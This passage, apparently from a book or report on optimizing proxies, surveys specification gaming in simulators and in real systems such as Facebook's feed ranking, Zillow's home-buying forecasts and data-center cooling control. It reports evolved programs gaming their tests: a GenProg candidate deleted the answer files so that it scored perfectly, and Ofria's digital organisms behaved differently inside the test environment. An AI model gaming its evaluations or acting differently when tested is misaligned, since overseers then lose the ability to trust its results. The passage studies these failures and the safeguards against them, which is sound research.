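1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy over one second. At ten swings per second, its energy grows about fiftyfold. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but Lehman and colleagues describe the same pattern. The method worked well for typical movement, and the errors accumulated when creatures moved fast.

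His jumping creatures exploited a different error. If the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way, the collision code threw the creature into the air.

Nick Cheney's team evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During a long time step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program checked for a collision. The program then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team then increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator set its time steps.

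In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected slow progress, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs created forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

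### A million points in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play Atari games. In each round, their program tried 798 variations of a network and took a weighted average of the best 50. In Q*bert, a game about jumping between platforms, one of the resulting networks finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million points, but the game did not advance to the second level. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

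The network could not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. Two more training runs with the same settings produced networks that averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, so those networks probably never found the bug.

Another network repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the platforms. Lehman and colleagues call this a bug because, they say, the game did not count the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the network did lose a life but earned another with the points for killing the enemy. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues are right, the game may have worked as its developers intended, and the score was a poor guide to good play.

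### Box surfing and escapes from the arena

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulator with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The team called this "box surfing", and Quanta Magazine reports that none of them had predicted it.

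Box surfing worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, which the simulator allowed even when they were not touching the ground. An agent that gripped the box beneath it took the box along as it moved. A person standing on a crate can't do this because they have nothing outside the crate to push against. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Competition between the agents therefore partly closed the loophole without any change to the simulator.

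Some exploits took agents or objects out of the arena. Packt Hub reports that, in rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly if the reward did not discourage leaving. Hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. To keep agents inside, Baker and colleagues gave a reward of −10 to any agent that went too far outside an 18-meter square. Agents could still leave the arena despite this penalty, but they remained in the simulator.

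OpenAI describes unintended exploits of this kind as quite common. Krakovna and colleagues maintain a catalog of varied examples, compiled from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. In one, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. In another, a program about to lose a hockey video game triggered a bug that made an opposing player disappear. A comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post about the catalog, quotes a case in which the simulator was itself a learned model. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing at it.

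Some entries in the catalog are badly chosen rewards rather than simulator bugs. Many of its entries come from Lehman and colleagues, so the two collections aren't independent evidence.

### What kept the exploits contained

Most simulator exploits are useless outside the simulator. The energy that Sims's swimmers gained from arithmetic errors existed only in his program, and a million points in Q*bert have no value outside the game. A language model may carry a general habit of gaming tests from training into other work, but a trick that depends on one program's bug works only in that program. An exploit can still be dangerous if the controller that learned it is used on real equipment. Feldt's brake controllers scored perfectly by creating enormous forces, which on a real carrier could have wrecked the aircraft and killed the pilot.

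A limited action space offers a different kind of protection. Sims's creatures could only apply forces at their joints, and the Q*bert networks could only choose joystick movements. Bugs changed what those actions did inside the simulation, but no action opened a file on the host computer or sent a message. Because this protection works even when nobody notices the exploit, it is probably the most dependable kind. It can still fail, because a simulator is a program running on a computer, and an unusual input may affect more than the simulated world.

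Designers also looked at the results before using them. Judged by score alone, useless behavior often looked like progress. Peter Krcah measured how well virtual creatures jumped by how high their lowest block rose above the ground. Some improved almost tenfold, but when he watched them he saw tall poles that kicked off the ground and toppled head first. The flaw there was in the reward, but watching can expose a simulator bug just as well. Feldt became suspicious because his search had succeeded too quickly. In another project, an expert rejected high-scoring maps of underground rock because no one with experience of seismic data could have believed them. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to view their simulated solutions regularly. This works best when the result looks absurd, as it did in all three cases.

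Once designers find a bug, they can fix it and run the search again, usually losing only computing time. During the development of NERO, a video game with evolving robots, a bug in the game's engine let the robots learn to wiggle up vertical walls. The developers fixed the bug, and the robots went back to walking around walls.

Fixing one simulator bug gives little idea of how many remain. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the score. The search put every atom at the same point in space, which the model did not rule out. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

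The last protection is that a controller that depends on false physics will usually fail on a real machine, so a trial there can reveal the exploit. But the trial is safe only if failure would do little harm. Swift's designers could risk a small drone in a hangar, but testing Feldt's brakes with a pilot on board would have been reckless.

A real-world trial also can't remove exploits that rely on real physical effects. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a physical chip, with no simulator, to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The circuit did this perfectly, but it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip and on the temperature of the laboratory. Its performance got worse when he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. A trial on the original chip would not have shown that the circuit could fail on others.

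Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are one example of a broader problem, which is that designers make false assumptions about the environment. Designers of a system that manages real traffic, for example, might assume that the routing software has no security flaws. If the system found and exploited such a flaw, the exploit would work in the real world because the flaw would exist in the real software.

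### When a program could affect its own test

Lehman and colleagues also describe cases in which evolved programs interfered with the systems that tested them. These cases are harder tests of containment because some of the usual protections were missing.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In one set of experiments, it scored each candidate program by comparing the program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files with the correct answers when it ran. The scoring program treated the missing files as a perfect match, so it gave full marks to that candidate and to all the others.

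The system lacked the protection of a limited action space. The candidates were ordinary programs that could delete files, including the files that defined their objective. Deleting those files damaged a real computer, though the damage was probably easy to undo. The score rewarded this deletion, and Lehman and colleagues describe nothing in the score that discouraged the loss of other files.

The sudden run of perfect scores looked wrong, so people examined the programs by hand. Changing the scoring or banning certain behaviors eventually produced programs that worked. The broken candidates were useless as repairs, so nobody who looked at them would have wanted to install them.

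In the second case, students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to compete at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far from the center. It evolved to open with such a move, which won many games because other programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

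This network could only name a square, but the effects of its moves were less limited because other programs had to process them and some handled them badly. The exploit was also useful outside any simulator, as it defeated programs that other students had written. The harm stayed small mainly because of the setting. Some students lost a class competition because of the crashes, and people worked out the cause afterward. Using up the memory could have done more damage on a computer that was also running something important.

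In the third case, inspection itself failed. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

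Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched those of the main environment. This helped, but certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms then evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

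The organisms that the automatic test was supposed to remove had been passing it. The test results alone would not have revealed the problem. Ofria found it because he was also watching copying rates in the main population, which he expected to stay the same. He could also keep altering the experiment until a fix worked.

### Exploits that nobody noticed

Lehman and colleagues asked for cases on mailing lists for researchers in the field, received 90 submissions, and selected 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Neither their collection nor Krakovna and colleagues' catalog includes the number of experiments that ran without an exploit, so neither can be used to estimate how common exploits are. Obvious and entertaining cases are probably overrepresented in both.

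Many other cases go unpublished because journals expect researchers to report the final, successful experiment, and papers usually leave out the failed attempts before it. Sims is a partial exception because his web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a video of outtakes in which "unexpected methods of cheating were discovered".

Collections of simulator exploits include only those that somebody noticed. Suppose a simulated walking robot gains 3% in speed from a small error in how the simulator handles friction. Its designers would probably report it as a slightly better robot. Running the simulation again would produce the same gain, so they would need a real robot or an independently written simulator to discover the error. A study that uses only one simulator has no such check.

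The published cases are better evidence about serious harm, because people would probably notice if a simulated creature damaged something outside its simulator. But most of these programs could only move joints, press buttons or choose squares, so they had few ways to do such damage. GenProg's candidates had more freedom, and one of them deleted files within several generations, even though its only task was to repair a program.

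## Stationary environments and environments that react

Sims could fix a bug in his simulator and rerun his search because the simulator was stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state kept the same probability of each result.

An environment can drift for reasons unrelated to the system, as when sensors lose accuracy, machines wear out, or a pandemic empties the streets. A proxy that was sound at launch then becomes less accurate. The errors from drift arise regardless of what the system is optimizing, but a system that searches hard will still tend to pick the options whose errors raise its score.

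An environment can also respond to the system. If an app predicts a traffic jam, drivers avoid that road. A proxy can pass every test on past records and still fail soon after launch, because those records were collected before anyone was reacting to the system.

Finally, an opponent may adapt on purpose, as spam senders do and as researchers did when they attacked KataGo. The opponent looks for cases where the proxy is most wrong, so good accuracy on ordinary cases offers little protection.

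### When a prediction changes the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that influence the outcomes they predict. In one example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on recent outcomes, but the previous model has already influenced those outcomes.

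Suppose the average outcome is 10 plus the last prediction multiplied by e, where e measures how strongly people react. Each retraining sets the prediction to the average outcome just observed. The first prediction is 10, the average outcome before anyone used the model.

| | Prediction, e = 0.5 | Prediction, e = 1.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Launch | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 retraining | 15 | 22 |
| After 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
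| After 3 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| After 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| After 5 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

When e is 0.5, a prediction of 20 produces an average outcome of 20, and each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 20. When e is 1.2, the only prediction that equals the average outcome it produces is −50, and each retraining increases the prediction's distance from −50 by 20%.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model at a balance point "performatively stable", because retraining would return the same model. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

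e < γ/β

where γ is the least curvature of the error measure and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error the two are equal, so the threshold is 1. The result also requires small changes in the model to have limited effects. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, and retraining flips between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app could behave this way if every driver avoided a predicted jam and returned once the app predicted a clear road.

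A stable point isn't necessarily a good one. If the outcomes in the table are default rates in percent, the bank's forecast settles at 20% and is exactly right on average, but defaults have doubled. Forecast accuracy is a proxy for good lending, and here it doesn't reflect the increase in defaults.

A model that accounts for its own influence can instead reduce its error by exaggerating. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on a forecast of 75% heads, which is correct. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

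Perdomo and colleagues also cover loan applicants who change their records, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer without becoming more likely to repay. Their theory assumes that the same model always gets the same response. This is reasonable for a crowd with settled habits, but an opponent who keeps learning may learn to beat a model that is safe today. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the theory also assumes people's responses vary smoothly with the model, while most work on strategic behavior starts from what people want.

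Designers may not know which kind of change they face. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect drift caused by a model's own predictions.

### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would change how it ranked posts in its News Feed, where users spent most of their time on the site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. The company was also worried because comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017.

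*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents to describe Facebook's proxy, a score for "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

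This was a plausible measure of friendly contact, and according to an internal memo, users did see posts from close connections as more meaningful. But people also comment when they are angry, and publishers and political parties began to write for the new formula. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and told Facebook's researchers that "you use what works".

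In the selection models described earlier, the program chose from a fixed range of candidates, but here people were producing new candidates with the kind of error that the score rewarded.

Internal tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the site fell, as the company had expected. Although the score and some business measures had improved, many users felt in repeated surveys that summer that the quality of their feeds had declined. Their judgment was closer to the stated goal than those measures were.

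How much harm the change did is disputed. A Facebook spokesman said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which research had traced back decades. Some critics had their own interests at stake. BuzzFeed's chief executive objected that the formula rewarded divisive posts, but his company had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Political parties might prefer to blame Facebook for their own negativity. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan separatism, so it's unclear how much of the rise ranking caused.

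Facebook's later experiments give more direct evidence about the part of the formula that promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, giving this part less weight for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to apply the change more widely if it meant a material loss in the interaction score, so the proxy had become a goal in itself. In 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

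### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018. It made owners cash offers, renovated the homes and resold them. The true goal was profit, but Zillow did not know the resale price when it made an offer, so it relied on a forecast. Fortune (2021) quotes the chief executive, Rich Barton, saying that the program depended on accurate forecasts three to six months ahead.

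In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In November, Zillow (2021) announced that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It reduced the stated value of the homes it held by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. It closed its home-buying program and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

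Barton's explanation was that prices had been far less predictable than the company expected. If he is right, Zillow is mainly a case of outside drift. The wind-down partly supports his account, because Zillow (2022) reported that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. The company's forecasts had apparently gone from too optimistic to too pessimistic.

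Investors who sued the company give a different account, which is summarized in court rulings that Zillow (2026) attached to a petition to the Supreme Court. Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and was aiming to buy 5,000 homes a month. Under a program called Project Ketchup, managers allegedly added as much as 7% to the prices the algorithm suggested, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), an earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, adds that Zillow allegedly tried to save money by paying contractors less for renovations. Many refused the work, leaving Zillow with a backlog of homes exposed to any fall in the market.

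If the investors are right, people overrode the algorithm to meet a second proxy, the number of homes bought, which would have increased the risk. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on October 5, 2026, as reported in *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal group that had supported Zillow's petition. A trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

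The sellers' choices may also have mattered, though neither side's account measures this. Owners know things about their homes that a model has no data on, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so that the forecast is right on average. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, three-quarters of the homes bought are overpriced, and the buyer overpays by an average of 2.5%. Testing the forecast on all homes would not reveal this loss.

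### Matching drivers to riders at Lyft

Learned optimization has also had good results in a market where people react. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced across its network in 2021. Every few seconds, the system decides which waiting riders to match with which available drivers. Sending the nearest driver keeps each pickup short, but it can leave too few drivers where riders will soon need them.

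Lyft's system estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Ignoring cancellations and the discount on later earnings, it values a trip at

fare + value of the destination − value of the current location

Suppose a driver's current location is worth $225. A $45 trip to a place worth $200 then has a value of $20, while a $45 trip to a place worth $150 has a value of −$30. The program chooses the set of matches with the highest total value, and no driver or rider can be matched more than once.

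These estimates have to change when demand changes. The team began the project in early 2020, as the pandemic cut demand sharply. Earlier systems, including one at the Chinese company DiDi, learned from stored data and then used the same estimates for perhaps a week. Lyft's system updates its estimates continually, using new data on trips and idle time. In Miami, for example, the estimates rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to normal several days later.

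Lyft could not test the new method by giving it to half of its users. If the method moved drivers to better places, the other half would benefit too, and the comparison would understate the effect. So the company switched each entire region between the old and new methods. In a simplified version of the design, it chose one period at random for the new method, used the old method in the next, and reversed the order a week later. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last more than four hours, and the team discarded data from around each switch.

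Over about a month, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, using internal models.

Most of the researchers worked at Lyft. They say that drivers benefited, but their table of results has no figure for drivers' earnings. The experiment was better at detecting quick reactions than slow ones, because drivers who gradually changed their working hours or moved to a competitor would have affected both methods alike. Still, the measures of service, which were separate from the estimated earnings that the program maximized, improved together.

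Tests of feed ranking have a similar problem. If Facebook tries a new formula on 1% of users, publishers will keep writing for the other 99%, so the test can't show how publishers would respond to a full launch.

### When retraining helps

Retraining can handle outside drift if outcomes arrive quickly compared with the pace of change and the mistakes made in the meantime are tolerable. Lyft learns the result of a match by the end of the trip, and a bad match means somebody loses a few minutes or a fare. Zillow had to wait months to learn what a home would sell for, while it kept buying thousands more. According to the investors' complaint, it updated its model in June 2021 to react faster to market trends after underestimating how quickly prices were rising. Such an update helps while a trend lasts but can make forecasts worse when the trend ends.

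When people react to the system, the effect of retraining depends on the strength and direction of their reaction. Retraining stabilizes if the reaction is weak, though perhaps at a bad outcome, but it worsens the problem if a strong reaction reinforces each prediction. In the e = 1.2 example, smaller updates would only delay the runaway. They can stop the forecast from overshooting when people act against it, as drivers do when they avoid a predicted jam.

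Against a deliberate opponent, retraining mostly fixes weaknesses that someone has already exploited, as it did with KataGo. It can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks difficult enough, but the designers have to keep doing it.

Retraining also doesn't change the objective. A model that predicted comments perfectly would have been better at finding the posts that made Facebook's users angry, and new data from publishers who had adapted would have included more of those posts for it to promote. To fix that, Facebook had to change what the score rewarded.

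## Data-center cooling: fixed limits, a fallback controller and human override

Data-center cooling equipment changes over time, but it doesn't adapt to a formula as Facebook's publishers did. The harder problem was that engineers had no faithful simulator to train in, and a bad mistake could overheat thousands of working servers. Google and other groups let programs learn from real plants anyway. They relied on protections outside the learned part of the system, chiefly fixed limits on the program's commands, a conventional controller ready to take over, and a switch people could use at any time.

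In a typical plant, air carries heat away from the servers and passes it to cold water. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, cool the water again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, put cooling at 30% to 40% of a data center's electricity use. The settings are hard to choose by hand because they interact. For instance, running the towers harder uses more power but lets the chillers use less, and the best balance shifts with the weather and the amount of heat to remove.

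### From advice to direct control at Google

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a program that recommended settings, which operators checked and carried out. Its proxy objective was power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1 would mean no energy went to cooling or other overhead. Neural networks trained on sensor records predicted future PUE. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the program could avoid recommendations likely to break operating limits.

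PUE is a slightly imperfect proxy for total energy use, because power for the fans inside servers normally counts as computing energy. Suppose the computers use 1,000 kilowatts and everything else uses 200, for a PUE of 1.2. If the program saves 20 kilowatts of cooling power by letting the room get warmer, and the servers' fans then use 30 more, total consumption rises to 1,210 kilowatts but PUE falls to about 1.17. Temperature limits keep this effect small.

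Google reported that the program cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the overhead measured by PUE by 15%. As evidence, it published a graph of one typical test day, on which PUE dropped when the recommendations were on and rose when they were off. Jadhav and Liu write that the claim drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility. They attribute the criticism to Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, but that team, also at Google, credits DeepMind with having "demonstrated" that machine learning can improve PUE. The criticism is fair whoever first made it, because outsiders can't check a 40% saving from one day's graph.

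The operators said that following the recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018 a new version was controlling the cooling directly in several Google data centers, and Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight protections:

| Protection | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the program has low confidence |
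| Two-layer verification | Checks each order against safety limits in the cloud, then again at the data center |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program in contact with the plant |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a handover |
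| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when the AI system is off |
| Human override | Takes precedence over any action by the AI system |

Only uncertainty estimation clearly depends on the learned model. The others could still work if the model's predictions were badly wrong.

Google also confined the program to a narrow part of the plant's operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Cooling was 12% more efficient than it had been historically at launch, and about 30% more efficient nine months later, measured by the energy used per ton of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal). Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, as the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million. The figures are Google's own, and because they compare the system with past performance, changes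 in weather or equipment could explain part of the gain.

It is also unclear whether this system used reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict energy use and a search for the best action within safety limits, but they don't use the term. A later paper by DeepMind and Google describes its own reinforcement learning algorithm as "similar to the one used" in the data centers. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count Google's data centers as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. The label matters little for the safety of the optimization, because either way the program searched a very large number of possible actions for the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

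### How the published algorithm chooses settings

The later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), is the most detailed public account of the approach. It describes BCOOLER, a system that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, which provides building management systems. The test sites were a cooling plant on a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Neither was a data center.

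BCOOLER does not operate valves or motors itself. It chooses setpoints, the target values that ordinary controllers then try to reach, and it switches some equipment on or off. Every five minutes it goes through these steps:

1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are running.
2. It generates about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, most of them close to the current ones, and keeps only combinations that obey fixed limits on the settings.
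3. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes. They also predict the highest or lowest value of 24 sensor readings that have limits.
4. It removes every combination that the networks predict would break one of those limits, after adding a safety margin.
5. From the rest, it usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.
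6. It sends the choice to the building's control system, which runs its own safety checks and can change the order.

The margin and the penalty both come from disagreement among the ten networks, measured by the standard deviation of their predictions. For a reading with an upper limit, a combination survives step 4 if

average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit

In step 5, BCOOLER minimizes the average predicted energy use plus its standard deviation. The table shows three invented combinations for a plant whose water must stay at or below 45°F:

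| Combination | Predicted temperature | With margin | Predicted power | With penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 44.4 ± 0.3°F | 44.7°F | 500 ± 5 kW | 505 kW |
| B | 44.2 ± 1.0°F | 45.2°F | 480 ± 10 kW | 490 kW |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.4°F | 44.4°F | 490 ± 30 kW | 520 kW |

BCOOLER would reject B because the temperature might be too high. It would then choose A over C, although C has the lower predicted power, because the networks' predictions for A are closer together.

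As in the best-of-n examples, the winning combination may have scored well because of a prediction error, and such errors are most likely for settings the plant has rarely used. The networks' predictions usually differ for those settings, so the penalty makes them less likely to be chosen. The penalty doesn't help if all ten networks make the same error.

About 5% of the time, BCOOLER explores by choosing at random among promising combinations, favoring those for which the networks' predictions differ, because trying them provides the most information. Exploration comes after step 4, so the same predicted limits apply. The system retrains its networks daily on the data collected so far.

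### Limits on orders and limits on outcomes

Luo and colleagues had to keep BCOOLER within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. They could guarantee that it met the action limits, which makes those hard constraints in the full sense. For example, if a chiller's setpoint must not exceed a certain temperature, the program can compare the two numbers before it sends the command, without predicting anything.

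A limit on a future reading works only if the prediction is right. A chiller set to produce water at 44°F may fail to do so on a hot afternoon when it is already at full capacity. Luo and colleagues say these limits may be impossible to guarantee because weather and the behavior of a building's occupants are partly random. The building managers could tolerate small breaches. The team considered adding a penalty for each breach to the objective but found it very hard to get managers to say how large it should be.

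Lazic and colleagues show how a designer can build a hard constraint into the search itself. Their program controlled fans and water valves on the floor of a large Google data center. It could change each control only by a limited amount per step, because large swings may wear out hardware. The new value of a control was

old value + Δ × tanh(z)

cut off at the ends of its permitted range. Here z is whatever number the search comes up with, and Δ is the largest change allowed. Since tanh(z) always lies between −1 and 1, even an absurd value of z can't move a fan or valve by more than Δ. But the guarantee covers only the control. The temperature of the air reaching the servers still depended on the accuracy of the program's model.

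Hard constraints also have to be specified correctly. Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they found it much harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance, and none of them had previously needed to write limits precisely enough for a program. Some of the limits contradicted each other, and on several occasions no combination of settings satisfied them all. In other cases, BCOOLER's limits ruled out reasonable actions that the conventional controller took, and Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax those limits. Most of the errors they describe made the limits too strict, which wasted energy or returned control to the conventional system, whereas a missing limit would have been more dangerous and harder to notice.

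Fixed limits may reduce energy savings less than one might expect. Jadhav and Liu modeled the cooling of Frontier, an American supercomputer whose pumps ran at a few fixed speeds. In their model, an optimizer that could change water flow and temperature instantly saved 30.1% of the cooling system's energy. Limiting how fast it could change them reduced the saving only to 27.8%. Both figures come from the model, and nobody has shown that the real plant would save as much.

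### Savings and broken limits

To measure BCOOLER's savings, Luo and colleagues alternated control each day between BCOOLER and Trane's conventional controller, a set of rules known as the sequence of operations. They ignored the first two hours after each handover because the previous controller could still be affecting the plant. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Each trial lasted about three months.

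BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other. This is better evidence than a comparison with past performance, because both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season. Trane had also tuned its rules before the trials, so the savings over a typical plant might have been larger. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot or demand was high, because most machines were already near full power and there was less to optimize. The savings might have been smaller over several months of midsummer heat.

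According to the paper's introduction, BCOOLER saved energy while satisfying the system's constraints, but the results support a weaker claim. In one trial, BCOOLER kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Matching the existing controller is a reasonable standard for its replacement, although two controllers that break limits equally often may break them by different amounts. An automatic rule gave some protection against large breaches by returning control to the conventional system whenever BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance.

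### Learning from a plant that drifts

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of either plant, so BCOOLER could not learn from mistakes in simulation as the plasma and balloon controllers did. It had less than a year of records from the conventional controller, plus the data it collected while running the plant. One reading every five minutes gave it about 300 examples a day. The managers expected it to match the conventional controller within weeks.

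The conventional controller followed fixed rules and kept many settings the same, so its old records, though numerous, contained little information about what would happen if those settings changed. Early versions of BCOOLER's networks predicted energy use well from conditions such as the weather, without using the actions at all, so a controller built on them would have had no basis for choosing one action over another.

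Prediction accuracy was therefore a poor proxy for a useful model. Luo and colleagues replaced it with tests based on engineering knowledge. At one plant, for example, running two chillers used more energy than running one when demand was around 200 tons, but less when it was 800 tons. The team checked whether each new model reproduced dozens of relationships like this before deciding to use it. They sometimes accepted a model with less accurate predictions because it responded more sensibly to changes in the settings. They also removed the conventional controller's records from the training data, although these outnumbered BCOOLER's own by about ten to one.

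Lazic and colleagues had the same problem with records from conventional controllers. They compared a model trained on three hours of random but safely limited changes to the fans and valves with one trained on a week of ordinary records. Under similar conditions, power and water cost about 7% more with the second model, even though it had 56 times as much data. With a third model, trained on three hours of optimized control without deliberate exploration, they cost about 27% more.

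BCOOLER's environment also changed over time. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually made the chillers less efficient, and cleaning them caused a sudden jump in performance. Temperature sensors slowly lost accuracy, and their readings shifted abruptly when technicians recalibrated them. Engineers revised the software that carried out BCOOLER's commands. Daily retraining helped the system adapt to these changes.

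BCOOLER learned to correct for a faulty sensor. A chiller's own thermometer once read 2°F higher than the main thermometer on the shared water pipe, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water at 43°F by the main reading. BCOOLER learned that it could save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F and still meet a limit of 45°F on the main thermometer. The limit relied on the main thermometer being accurate. If that thermometer had been reading too low, the same behavior would have kept the reading within the limit while the water became too warm, and the building managers would have needed a separate measurement to find out.

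### Penalties in place of limits

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller in a large commercial data center in China. The controller adjusted the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms that ran a video-sharing website. The team trained it entirely on 15 to 20 months of existing records, without a simulator or experiments on the plant.

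Unlike BCOOLER, this system did not filter out actions that might make the room too hot. Its reward included a penalty for each temperature reading:

ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

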